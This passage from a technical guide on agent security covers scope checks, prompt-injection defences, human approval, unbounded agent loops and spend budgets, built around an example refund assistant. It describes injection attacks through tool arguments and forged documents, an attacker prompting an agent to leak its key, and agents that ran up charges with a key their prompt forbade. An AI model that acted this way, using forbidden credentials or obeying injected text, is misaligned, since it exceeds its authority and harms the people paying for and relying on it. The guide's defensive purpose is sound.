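In tests by Xu and colleagues, single agents whose calls were not checked against the user's original request took a forbidden action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate averaged 11.7% when supervisor agents divided the work among others, and reached 19.8% with three levels of agents. The user's restriction usually disappeared the first time one agent restated the task to another. Checking each call against the original request reduced forbidden actions for every combination of models, and lowered the share of completed tasks by 1.6 percentage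 points overall. When the policy was instead passed from agent to agent, the agents narrowed it so much that it blocked up to 54.5% of necessary calls.

These results cover only agents that overstep by accident, because MasDrift contains no attacks. An attacker might get past the scope check more often, since the model that judges scope reads the call's arguments, which injected text may have shaped. For instance, an attacker could use a refund tool's free-text `reason` field to argue that the refund is in scope. The tests also had no live users. They approved every confirmation request automatically but counted each one as a successful interception, so the reported reduction assumes that real users would have decided correctly.

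*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) relies less on a model's judgement. A model still turns the user's request into permissions, but fixed code then checks each call's values and where they came from. If a user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, the code accepts an account number from that bill and rejects one from another message, even when the tool and amount are the same. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, this cut the attack success rate on one model from 21.2% to 0%, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 2 percentage points. Checking the origin wouldn't help if the bill itself were forged.

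Mellafe Zuvic's rule would exclude both designs because a model writes part of the policy. That seems too strict when the model can only narrow what fixed checks already allow. Neither policy-writing model receives retrieved documents or tool results, so instructions injected into an email can't reach it directly. If the model misinterprets the request, the clerk's ordinary limits still apply. ToolFence needs more caution where a second model can grant a missing permission during the run, because a mistake there widens access.

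Many products can avoid interpreting the request. If the clerk opens a support ticket linked to order 1182 before typing, the server can identify the order from the ticket.

### When a person approves

A human reviewer can judge what no rule covers, such as whether a customer's story about a lost parcel is plausible. The reviewer needs the order, customer and amount from the application's records, because a summary written by the agent could repeat an attacker's claims.

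The approval must also apply only to the call that the reviewer saw. Otherwise a manager could approve $40 for order 1182, and the program could then run the call with different arguments. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that stores each approval with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the complete call. Changing any argument changes the hash and cancels the approval.

People who have to approve frequent requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure is weak evidence by itself because most of those commands are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports stronger evidence from a controlled test, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly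 dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with a model that reviews commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care with their own company's money. But the decline within sessions is a good reason to ask for approval rarely. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people scrutinise larger and less frequent decisions. If Acme's clerks make 200 refunds a day and ten of them exceed $100, a manager can review those ten properly.

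### The repaired refund tool

Assume that `answer` now also receives the ticket the clerk has open, which the server loads with the tenant filter, and that `payments.refund` accepts an idempotency key.

```python
def issue_refund(caller, ticket, order_id, amount):
    order = orders.get(order_id, where={"tenant": caller.tenant})
    if (order is None or order.id != ticket.order_id
            or not caller.may("refund", order)):
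        raise PermissionError("refund not permitted")
    if not 0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded:
        raise PermissionError("amount out of range")
    if not (amount <= caller.refund_limit
            or approvals.granted(ticket.id, order.id, amount)):
        return approvals.request(ticket.id, order.id, amount)
    return payments.refund(order.id, amount, payment_token(caller),
                           idempotency_key=f"refund-{ticket.id}")

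# In answer(), replacing the earlier entry in functions:
                 "issue_refund": partial(issue_refund, caller, ticket)
```

The call for order 1190 now fails because the ticket concerns order 1182. A $480 refund of order 1182 also fails, because the customer paid only $40. The ticket determines the order, so the developer could drop `order_id` from the tool's schema. Keeping it lets the program detect a mismatch, which may be a sign of prompt injection, instead of refunding a different order from the one in the model's output.

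A refund above the clerk's limit needs approval from a manager at the same tenant, and the approval covers only that ticket, order and amount. The `approvals` code must prevent clerks from approving their own requests.

The idempotency key depends only on the ticket, so a loop that repeats the call can't issue the refund twice. A clerk who needs to make a second partial refund has to open another ticket.

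This design relies on the clerk or the order system to link the ticket to its order. If a model creates that link from the customer's email, the attacker can once again choose the order.

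## When does an agent loop lack an effective limit?

The refund tool can no longer pay twice on one ticket, but the loop that calls it can still run indefinitely. Suppose an Acme clerk asks about a discount that none of Acme's documents mention. The model outputs a search, which finds nothing useful, so it outputs the same search in different words, and so on.

Hou, Wang and colleagues call this failure an *infinite agentic loop* in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026). They define it as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls, agent runs or workflow steps, with no effective bound to stop it. A feedback path is a route through the program on which the result of one pass becomes input to the next. Most runs of such a loop end after a few turns, but it is called infinite because nothing in the code guarantees that every run will end.

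A question asked in good faith, like the clerk's, can cause this. So can an attacker who submits only ordinary input, such as a support ticket that makes the model look for a page that doesn't exist.

### An exit that depends on the model

The assistant's loop has an exit, `if not calls: return`, but the model's output determines whether the program reaches it. An *effective bound* is a limit that will eventually stop the repeated path, whatever the model or a tool returns. To test for one, an auditor can imagine a model that always returns whatever keeps the loop going. "Stop after eight turns" passes this test, but "stop when the model stops calling tools" and "stop when a second model approves the draft" both fail.

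OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's Agents SDK framework for building agents, describes two ways a run can stop. It usually ends when the output contains no tool calls, but it stops with an error if it exceeds `max_turns`.

A timeout can also limit an agent loop, but only if it covers the whole loop. Temporal makes software for long-running jobs, and its *LangGraph integration* includes a sample agent with a `while True` loop that returns only when the model's output names the action "final". Each model call and tool call has a 30-second timeout. This stops a call that hangs but doesn't limit the number of calls, so a loop of two-second calls could run indefinitely.

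Even a turn counter fails if some path skips it:

```python
turns = 0
while turns < 8:
    reply = ask_model(items)
    if not reply.text and not reply.calls:
        continue                   # this is wrong because it skips the count
    turns += 1
    ...
```

for turn in range(8):              # counts every pass: right
    reply = ask_model(items)
    ...
```

A counter in a local variable can also restart at zero if the process stops and another resumes the run. LangChain's *agent server changelog* describes an option that lets another copy of the server take over a run from its last saved state. If an application resumes runs this way, it should save the count with the rest of the run's state.

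### A limit inside another loop

```python
approved = False
while not approved:                                   # no limit here: wrong
    draft = Runner.run_sync(writer, task, max_turns=10).final_output
    approved = reviewer_accepts(draft)
```

An auditor who searches this file for `max_turns` will find a limit that stops each run of the writer after ten turns, but the outer loop can start any number of runs. Hou and colleagues accept an inner limit only if it also constrains the outer path. Running the writer inside a `for attempt in range(3)` loop would limit it to 30 model calls, plus three reviews.

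Nested limits multiply, so a program can make many model calls even when every loop has a limit. If an agent can take ten turns and start four sub-agents on each turn, and each sub-agent can also take ten turns, one request can cause 10 + 10 × 4 × 10 = 410 model calls. A reply in the forum thread *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?* recommends a hard limit on the whole run, plus a separate count of sub-agent calls.

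The outer loop may be in another file or another system. A job queue that reruns every failed job will rerun an agent that failed because it reached its limit.

### Common forms in code

Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 of these failures in public code. Retries without a limit were the most common, with 17 cases:

```python
# Ends only when the output parses: wrong
while True:
    try:
        return json.loads(ask_model(prompt))
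    except ValueError:
        pass

# Ends after three attempts: right
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        return json.loads(ask_model(prompt))
    except ValueError:
        pass
raise RuntimeError("no valid plan after three attempts")
```

In LiteRAG, a project on GitHub, the planner asks a model for a plan until the output parses, and ignores every parsing error. Each attempt uses the same prompt, so if the output is invalid because the prompt asks for a plan too long to fit in one reply, the next attempt will probably fail in the same way. Developers may still assume that a second or third attempt will work, since most outputs parse.

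One of the confirmed cases is in NVIDIA's `ai-virtual-assistant`, a published blueprint for building customer service assistants. Simplified, the loop is:

```python
while True:
    result = runnable.invoke(state)                  # a paid model call
    if not result.tool_calls and not result.content:
        state["messages"] += [("user", "Respond with a real output.")]
    else:
        return {"messages": result}
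```

If the model returns nothing, the program adds a line to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on attempts, time or conversation length. Hou and colleagues class this as tool-call iteration, but any tool call ends this loop, so it behaves more like a retry. It would run indefinitely only if the model kept returning empty output, which is presumably rare. The function appears to be a node (one unit of work) in a LangGraph workflow. If so, LangGraph's own limit wouldn't stop the loop, because LangGraph counts the whole function as one step.

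Tool calls without a cap, as in Acme and Birch's assistant, account for 16 cases. Bisheng, another open-source project, has a loop of this kind with a misleading `break`:

```python
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    reply = ask_model(messages)
    finish_reason = reply.finish_reason
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages += [reply, search_result(call)]
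        else:
            break                  # leaves only the for loop
```

If the model's output requests any other tool, the `break` ends the inner loop, and the outer loop calls the model again.

Another 14 cases involve agents that send each other messages without a turn limit. In AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of agents, a developer can end a conversation when a certain word appears:

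```python
# Ends only if an agent writes APPROVED: wrong
RoundRobinGroupChat([writer, reviewer],
    termination_condition=TextMentionTermination("APPROVED"))

# Also ends after 12 messages: right
RoundRobinGroupChat([writer, reviewer],
    termination_condition=TextMentionTermination("APPROVED")
                          | MaxMessageTermination(12))
```

Two polite agents could go on thanking each other and suggesting small changes without either one writing the word.

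Nine cases are cycles in a workflow. LangGraph, for example, represents a program as nodes joined by edges, so a loop need not contain the word `while`:

```python
graph.add_edge("draft", "check")

graph.add_conditional_edges("check", lambda s:
    END if s["valid"] else "draft")                        # wrong

graph.add_conditional_edges("check", lambda s:
    END if s["valid"] or s["tries"] >= 3 else "draft")     # right
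```

The `draft` node has to add one to `tries` on each pass, and no other node may reset it. LangGraph's general step limit will usually stop the first version eventually, but the run will end with an error instead of a result.

A developer can also write a limit that never takes effect:

```python
AgentExecutor(agent=agent, tools=tools, max_iterations=None)     # switched off

graph.invoke(state, {"configurable": {"recursion_limit": 10}})   # wrong place
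graph.invoke(state, {"recursion_limit": 10})                     # right
```

LangChain's LangGraph documentation requires the recursion limit to be set at the top level of the configuration, not under `configurable`. Attaching it to the compiled graph doesn't always work either. *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, by rkauf, describes a limit of 100 that worked locally but not on LangChain's hosting service, where runs still failed at 25. rkauf noticed because the limit in force was too low, but a developer who sets a limit of 10 and gets 25 sees no error.

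Some software ignores a configured limit by design. Bernstein's *MAX TURNS*, from the documentation of a tool that launches agents, explains that when an adapter doesn't support an explicit turn limit, the tool logs a warning and runs the task with a limit it computes itself. According to LangChain's documentation, one of its packages rejects any `recursion_limit` below 25 and uses another setting instead. An auditor should therefore confirm a limit by running the agent with a stand-in model that never finishes.

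### How IAL-Scan finds unbounded loops

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a static analysis tool, which examines source code without running it. The tool reconstructs the feedback paths because searching for `while True` would miss the workflow cycle above and report many harmless loops.

It begins by extracting facts from the code. For the assistant's original `answer` function, the main facts would be these:

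| Kind of fact | In the assistant |
|---|---|
| Controller (what decides whether to repeat) | `while True` |
| Costly operation | `llm.responses.create(...)` |
| Growing state | `items += reply.output` |
| Exit | `if not calls: return`, which depends on model output |
| Bound | None |

IAL-Scan then joins the facts into a graph. Some edges are visible in the source, such as one function calling another, but others exist only because of a framework. For example, `graph.add_edge("draft", "check")` makes LangGraph run `check` after `draft`, although neither function calls the other. IAL-Scan uses models of eight frameworks to add these edges, as well as edges for tool calls and handoffs between agents.

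Next, the tool looks for cycles by finding groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. It keeps a cycle only if an agent's entry point leads to it and the cycle repeats agent actions or costly operations, or makes state grow. It discards ordinary loops, such as those that read a stream or page through results.

For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan identifies the controller and classifies what decides whether the loop continues, such as a fixed count, model output, a tool's result or an exception. It then checks whether a limit covers that controller or the whole repeated path. A framework's default limit counts if it covers the path, but a limit on a nested agent doesn't count for the loop around it.

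Finally, a language model reviews the ambiguous cases. It receives the relevant code and can only give reasons to drop a report, for instance that the code is a test. IAL-Scan accepts a reason only if the code supports it and it doesn't contradict the earlier analysis.

IAL-Scan might still miss the assistant's loop, because the assistant uses none of the eight frameworks. Hou and colleagues list handwritten tool-call loops among the failures that the tool missed.

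### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 Python repositories from GitHub, each with at least one star and some working agent code. The static stages produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the model's review reduced them to 74 reports. Two of the researchers then read each report independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They confirmed 68 of the reports (91.9%) as failures, across 47 projects. The other six loops had a bound that the tool missed, such as a counter outside the loop body.

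To see what each part of the tool contributes, the researchers removed one part at a time and repeated the analysis on the 264 projects. They also ran the complete tool three times. The last column below shows the total number of reports minus the number of confirmed failures.

| Version | Static candidates | Reports | Of the 68 failures | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, first run | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
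| Complete, second run | 340 | 73 | 64 | 9 |
| Complete, third run | 340 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Without framework models | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| Without the test for agent activity | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| Without the bound check | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Without the filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
| Without the model's review | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

The framework models and the model's review clearly matter, since removing either one adds more than 200 false reports. The evidence for the bound check is much weaker. Hou and colleagues write that removing it loses confirmed failures and adds false reports, but the third run of the complete tool had the same totals as the version without the check. The reviewing model may already detect many bounds, which would make the separate check partly redundant.

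The reviewing model also made a large difference. With GPT-5.5, the first run kept all 68 failures. Three other models, given the same 340 candidates, kept 41, 47 and 54.

The researchers compared IAL-Scan with two simpler methods that also used GPT-5.5. In the first, OpenAI's coding agent Codex analysed each whole repository and found 50 of the 68 failures. It used about 34 times as many tokens per project as IAL-Scan, and timed out or failed on 75 of the 264 projects. The second method, prompting the model directly with one file at a time, found 23. It was limited to 80 files per project and 3,000 characters per file, and covered only 12,958 of the 34,634 files, so its score is weak evidence of what the model could find in code it was given.

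All 68 failures in the reference set came from IAL-Scan's own first-run reports, so the tool could not have missed any of them, while every disagreement counted against the other methods. To look for misses, Hou and colleagues checked 239 places that only the simpler methods had reported and found seven more failures. With those included, IAL-Scan found 68 of 75, or 91%. Even that is probably too high, because the total excludes any failure that every method missed.

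The 47 projects are good evidence that developers leave agent loops without an effective limit even when they use frameworks that offer one. They make up 0.7% of the 6,549 projects, but that figure isn't a reliable estimate of how common the defect is. The search for misses covered only the 264 projects with candidates, so the other 6,285 could contain any number of failures that IAL-Scan can't recognise. Public repositories with one star or more may also differ from the private code of companies with paying customers. The reviewers confirmed failures by reading code, which shows that a loop has no strong bound but not how often it runs away.

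### Step limits in agent frameworks

| Setting | Default | What one step counts | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph `recursion_limit` | 25 in JavaScript; Python sources differ | One round of nodes, called a super-step | Raises `GraphRecursionError` |
| OpenAI Agents SDK `max_turns` | 10 | One model call and any tool calls it produces | Raises `MaxTurnsExceeded` |
| LangChain `ModelCallLimitMiddleware` | No limit | One model call | Ends the run |
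| LangChain `ToolCallLimitMiddleware` | No limit | One tool call | Lets the run continue |

LangChain's *recursion_limit* reference also gives 25 for Python. But krishnaik.in's *When a loop will not stop*, a LangGraph 1.2 lesson, describes the default as high enough that a sensible program never reaches it, which seems inconsistent with 25, so an auditor should check the installed version. For the Agents SDK, OpenAI's *Runner* reference names the constant `DEFAULT_MAX_TURNS` but doesn't give its value. Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party copy of the documentation, shows 10.

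The two LangChain settings have no effect until a developer adds them and chooses a number. According to LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* reference, the model-call limit can apply to one run or to a *thread*, a conversation that spans several runs. A run limit resets with each new user message. The tool-call limit defaults to `continue`, according to LangChain, so it restricts tools without necessarily stopping model calls. A run that relies on it still needs a limit on model calls or super-steps. Other names to search for are `max_iterations` in LangChain's older `AgentExecutor`, `max_iter` in CrewAI, and AutoGen's termination conditions.

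These units aren't interchangeable. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked how a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls could succeed under a LangGraph limit of 50. In reply, pawel-twardziak explained that all the tool calls in one round share a super-step, so the run used about 34 super-steps. The same run would fail under the Agents SDK's default limit of ten turns.

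The reply also gives a formula for LangChain's JavaScript agents. With a limit of L super-steps, the number of model calls N satisfies

N ≤ (L − s) / (h + 2)

where s is the number of hooks (functions that a developer attaches to the agent) that run once at the start or end, and h is the number that run before or after every model call. The 2 stands for the model call and the round of tools that follows it. With the default of 25 and no hooks, the agent can make 12 model calls. Adding a single hook before each model call, perhaps just to write a log, reduces that to 8.

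### Choosing a number

The turn limit should depend on what the product's tasks need. A developer can record how many turns successful runs take, set the limit somewhat above the longest legitimate run, and log every run that reaches it. The assistant usually needs two or three turns, so a limit of eight leaves room for a few failed searches. A coding agent needs far more. AtomCode, an open-source coding agent, has no turn limit unless the user sets one. By default it relies on a safety cap of 200 tool calls, which wouldn't stop a loop that repeats model calls without calling any tools.

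In the forum thread, pawel-twardziak recommends two limits for LangGraph: a limit on model or tool calls based on the product's needs, and a `recursion_limit` five to ten times higher than the worst expected run, as a backstop. This seems sensible as long as the call limit is in place. With only the backstop, a runaway loop could do several times the work of the longest legitimate run before it stopped.

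When a run reaches its limit, LangChain advises checking for an unintended cycle before raising the limit, and shows a limit of 1,000 for graphs complex enough to need it. The krishnaik.in lesson calls raising the limit "almost never the fix". If the run's state is the same on every pass, a higher limit only delays the error.

### Stopping without half-finished actions

A limit that raises an error can hide work the agent has already done. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer describes runs that completed some of their work and then failed without returning output. Retrying raised the same error. If this happened just after the assistant issued a refund, the clerk would see a failure and might issue the refund again by hand.

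Frameworks offer several ways to return a useful result when a run nears or reaches its limit. The Agents SDK accepts a handler that supplies a final answer when the run reaches `max_turns`. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows a LangGraph node that checks how many steps remain and finishes early. Cognipeer's *Limits and Token Management*, from a smaller agent framework, describes marking excess tool calls as skipped and then instructing the model to answer directly. That instruction doesn't guarantee an answer, so tools should also be unavailable on the last turn.

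The assistant's repaired loop does this:

```python
MAX_TURNS, MAX_TOOL_CALLS = 8, 20

# In answer(), replacing the while loop:
    used = 0
    for turn in range(MAX_TURNS):
        last = turn == MAX_TURNS - 1
        reply = llm.responses.create(
            model="gpt-6-astra", tools=TOOLS, input=items,
            tool_choice="none" if last else "auto",
            instructions=SYSTEM.format(t=caller.tenant))
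        items += reply.output
        calls = [i for i in reply.output if i.type == "function_call"]
        if last or not calls:
            return reply.output_text or "The request is unfinished."
        for call in calls:
            used += 1
            if used > MAX_TOOL_CALLS:
                result = "Skipped: tool limit reached"
            else:
                result = functions[call.name](**json.loads(call.arguments))
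            items.append({"type": "function_call_output",
                          "call_id": call.call_id,
                          "output": json.dumps(result)})
```

On the eighth turn, the program sets `tool_choice="none"` so that OpenAI's service won't produce tool calls, and `if last` ends the run even if the output contains one. The second limit is needed because a single turn can contain many tool calls. The program checks both limits between tool calls, so neither can interrupt a refund halfway through.

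The model's final summary of the work may still be wrong, so the clerk's screen should list completed refunds from the application's records instead.

A limit can stop the loop partway through an action that takes more than one tool call. If the assistant had one tool to cancel a delivery and another to refund the order, the loop could stop between the two calls, leaving the customer with neither the goods nor the money. A single tool that does both in ordinary code avoids this, provided it records its progress so that a later job can finish the refund if the payments service is down.

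A step limit also can't stop a call that never returns, so each tool needs its own timeout. A timeout on the refund call doesn't show whether the money moved. The idempotency key based on the ticket makes it safe to retry the refund, as long as the retries are limited too.

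## What limits the money a run can spend?

The repaired loop makes at most eight model calls per question, but the cost of each call varies because providers charge by the token and each turn resends the whole conversation. The assistant therefore also needs a *spend limit*, a ceiling in money or tokens that the program enforces before each paid call.

### How the cost grows

Suppose the starting prompt has P tokens and each turn adds d more, from the model's output and the tools' results. Turn k reads P + (k − 1)d tokens, so n turns read

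nP + d · n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The table uses P = 4,000, d = 2,000 and an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens.

| Turns | Input tokens | Cost at full price | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 88,000 | $0.26 | $0.08 |
| 25 | 700,000 | $2.10 | $0.35 |
| 100 | 10,300,000 | $30.90 | $3.64 |

At full price, 100 turns cost about 15 times as much as 25.

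The last column shows the effect of *prompt caching*, in which the provider charges less for the part of a prompt that repeats an earlier one. Anthropic's *Rate limits* guide puts the price of cached tokens at a fraction of the usual input price, and the table assumes a tenth. Even with caching, 100 turns cost ten times as much as 25. If a run pauses until its cache expires, the provider charges full price again. Google also charges for the time the cache is stored, according to its *Billing* guide.

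Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. At $15 per million, 500 output tokens per turn would add $0.75 to the 100-turn run. Long prompts can also cost more per token. According to Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 has a higher rate for prompts over a certain length, so the price per token can rise partway through a conversation.

Four sub-agents that take 25 turns each would cost $8.40 at full price, much less than one agent taking 100 turns, because each sub-agent resends only its own history. But if they run in parallel, they spend the money faster, which leaves less time to notice a fault.

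Nested retries multiply the cost of the whole run. If a program tries every turn three times because the output doesn't parse, and a job queue then runs the failed job three times, the 100-turn run costs nine times as much, or $278. Google doesn't charge for requests that fail with a 400 or 500 error, but it does charge for a reply that the application can't parse, because the request itself succeeded.

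Eight turns can be expensive too. If a clerk pastes in a document of 300,000 tokens, the same eight turns cost about $7.50 instead of $0.26. 10,000 ordinary questions submitted by a script would cost about $2,600 without any run exceeding its step limit.

### Budgets for a call, a run, a user and a tenant

Each budget leaves a gap that the next one covers. The amounts here are examples for the assistant.

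| Budget | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Output per call | 2,000 tokens | Any number of calls |
| Per run | $0.50 | Any number of runs |
| Per user | $10 a day | Many users spending at once |
| Per tenant | $100 a day | Many tenants spending at once |

The tenant budget keeps one customer from using up money meant for the others, and the user budget keeps one clerk from locking out everyone else at Acme. As with the search filter, the user and tenant must come from the verified session, or a requester could spend another company's budget.

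An auditor should check whether a configured spending limit is shared or per person. In Anthropic's gateway for its developer tools, an organisation-wide cap of $500 a month is the default limit for each developer, so 200 developers could spend $100,000 a month in total.

The auditor also has to find when the check runs:

```python
# Reports the cost after the call: wrong
reply = llm.responses.create(**request)
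usage_log.add(caller.tenant, cost(reply.usage))

# Checks before the call: better, but parallel runs can still overspend
if budgets.left(caller.tenant) < max_cost(request):
    raise BudgetExceeded
reply = llm.responses.create(**request)
```

An auditor can find calls that skip the check by searching for the provider's client object. Embedding calls, sub-agents and tools that charge per use should all count against the same budgets.

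### Two runs and the last $5

Suppose Acme has $5 left for the day, and two clerks start runs at the same moment. Each run will cost $4.

| Step | Check, then spend | Left | Reserve, then settle | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run A reads $5 | $5 | Run A reserves $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Run B reads $5 | $5 | Run B requests $4, refused | $1 |
| 3 | Run A spends $4 | $1 | Run A spends $4 | $1 |
| 4 | Run B spends $4 | −$3 | Run A settles at $4 | $1 |

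On the left, both checks are correct when they run, but Acme still overspends by $3. Checking before every call instead of once per run reduces the overspend but doesn't eliminate it. If 200 calls that cost 8 cents each pass the check at the same time, they can exceed the budget by about $16.

On the right, the program sets aside the estimated cost before it spends anything. If run A had cost only $3, settling would have returned $1 to the budget. The reservation has to test the balance and change it in a single operation:

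```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET reserved = reserved + %(estimate)s
WHERE tenant_id = %(tenant)s
  AND spent + reserved + %(estimate)s <= ceiling
RETURNING tenant_id;       -- no row returned: refuse the call
```

PostgreSQL locks the row during the update, so run B's update waits for run A's and then tests the new total. After the call, a second update subtracts the estimate from `reserved` and adds the actual cost to `spent`.

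The ceiling holds only if the estimate is an upper bound. The program can count the input tokens before the call, and the output cap limits the output tokens. It should use the highest price that could apply, because it can't be sure of a cache discount. High estimates can block calls that would have fitted within the budget, but reserving for one call at a time limits this problem. The assistant's eighth turn reads 18,000 tokens, so with 2,000 tokens of output it needs a reservation of about 8 cents.

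### The repaired model call

```python
MAX_OUTPUT = 2_000
llm = OpenAI(max_retries=0)

def paid_call(caller, run_id, **request):
    estimate = max_price(count_tokens(request), MAX_OUTPUT)
    hold = budgets.reserve(estimate, run=run_id, user=caller.id,
                           tenant=caller.tenant)    # raises if any is short
    reply = llm.responses.create(max_output_tokens=MAX_OUTPUT, **request)
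    budgets.settle(hold, actual_price(reply.usage))
    return reply

# In answer(), replacing llm.responses.create(...):
        reply = paid_call(caller, run_id, model="gpt-6-astra", ...)
```

`budgets.reserve` updates the run, user and tenant budgets in one transaction, so if the reservation fails on one, the other two stay unchanged. Server code creates `run_id`. If a job queue restarts the run, it has to pass on the same `run_id`, because a new one would give the run a new budget.

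OpenAI's Python client retries some failed requests by default. Setting `max_retries=0` turns this off, so each reservation covers one request. If the call raises an error, the reservation stays in place, because a request that timed out may still appear on the bill. A later job can release the money after comparing the reservation with the provider's usage records.

A low output cap can cut an answer short, and the provider still charges for the tokens generated. When a budget runs out, `answer` should return the same "unfinished" message that it returns at the step limit, because the run may already have issued a refund.

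### Spending that bypasses the application

`paid_call` doesn't limit spending by someone who steals the provider key and calls the model directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a key stolen in March 2026 (METR, 2026). A researcher had put agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page that a bug silently disabled. The attacker found the server, prompted an agent to reveal its key, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

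METR didn't lose that sum in cash, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free. But this also meant there was no bill to limit spending, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on a key with free credits. The theft didn't stand out because METR's staff were used to heavy usage and spurious errors from large evaluations. METR has since added spend alerts to its keys where possible.

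An agent can also misuse a key that nobody has stolen. Improvado, a marketing analytics company, reports that its agents ran up $1,768 in charges in one night using a key that their prompt had told them not to use. They had run into an obstacle and found the key in their local environment. A developer can prevent both failures by keeping provider keys where the agent's tools can't read them.

### Limits in a gateway

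A *gateway* is a server that forwards model requests from a company's applications to the provider. It can hold the provider key and give each application or person a separate, limited key.

| Place | Whose spending it can limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | A run, user or tenant | Calls that skip the wrapper, stolen provider keys |
| Gateway | Any identity that it receives and verifies | Calls made directly with the provider key |
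| Model provider | Usually a project or organisation | Differences between tenants that share a project |

A gateway can have the same race condition as application code. Anthropic's gateway reads a developer's recorded spending before each request and adds the new cost after the response. Its documentation doesn't describe reserving the expected cost in between, so parallel requests could apparently all pass the check against the same recorded total. If the gateway can't reach its database within two seconds, it lets the request through by default. An auditor should look for `enforcement.fail_closed_on_error: true`, which makes the gateway refuse the request instead.

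The documentation for Oceans LLM, a small gateway project, describes a second budget check after the provider has answered. If a request's cost would exceed the budget, the gateway doesn't record it in its ledger. The provider has already done the work by then, so the check doesn't prevent the spending, and it could allow more. If the ledger shows $99 spent of a $100 budget, a $2 request passes the first check and fails the second, so the ledger stays at $99. Unless other code records the cost, the next $2 request also passes the first check.

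Attackers also target gateways, which hold valuable keys. In one intrusion that Google's Mandiant team investigated, an attacker used a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

### What the providers' limits do

A monthly limit blocks requests only if the developer also switches on "Enforce a hard limit", according to OpenAI's *Spend limits* guide. Alerts never stop requests. On Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that hosts models from several companies, the usual spending controls rely on billing data that can be a day old, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*.

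| Control | When spending reaches the amount | Documented delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Notification only | Not stated |
| OpenAI hard limit | Requests fail with error 429 | Short, so spending can slightly exceed the limit |
| Anthropic's cap for a usage tier | Requests fail with error 429 until next month | Not stated |
| Anthropic limit set by the customer | Requests fail with error 400 | Not stated |
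| Google Gemini project cap | The project's requests stop | Up to about 10 minutes |
| Google Gemini prepaid balance | All keys on the billing account stop | Usually minutes, and the balance can go negative |
| AWS Budgets | Alert, or an action the customer has set up | Up to 24 hours |

In a case from a Mandiant report, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). No attacker was involved. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would allow more than $8,000 of spending, and an alert based on day-old data would arrive long after the full $50,000 was spent. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026), Google's announcement of its project caps, states that customers pay for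 what they spend during the ten-minute delay.

Some spending limits also have exceptions for agents. Google warns that agent sessions and batch jobs may exceed a project's cap. At Anthropic, a limit on the default workspace might not cover Managed Agents sessions, although the organisation's limit does.

AWS has no built-in spending cap for individual Bedrock users, according to AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock*. The guide describes two substitutes that block a user's access after measuring their spending. One uses billing records that are about an hour late, and the other uses logs of model calls in nearly real time. AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection has covered other companies' models on Bedrock, such as Claude, since August 2026, but AWS (2026) describes it as a tool that detects unusual spending and sends alerts.

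Developers sometimes rely on two other settings that don't cap spending. The first is a rate limit, which restricts usage per minute. Anthropic's lowest listed limit for Claude Opus 5.5 is 2 million uncached input tokens per minute. At the illustrative $3 per million, a loop that stayed within that limit could spend $8,640 a day on input alone. The second is a prepaid balance that refills automatically. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a software executive whose weekend coding session cost $1,000, charged automatically to a card on auto-renew. Google recommends automatic refills to avoid interruptions, but lets customers set a monthly maximum for them.

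For Acme and Birch, provider limits work best as a backstop behind the application's own budgets. If both companies share one OpenAI project, a runaway Acme job that reaches the project's monthly limit also cuts off Birch. The limit should therefore be well above normal use but low enough that whoever pays for the project could afford to lose the whole amount.

Reaching a provider's limit can also start a retry loop, because many programs treat error 429 as a temporary rate limit and try again. When an organisation reaches its tier's cap at Anthropic, the same error lasts until the next month unless it gets a higher limit, so retrying is useless. The program should check for a detailed error code, such as `enforced_spend_limit_reached` or OpenAI's `project_spend_limit_exceeded`, and stop if it finds one.

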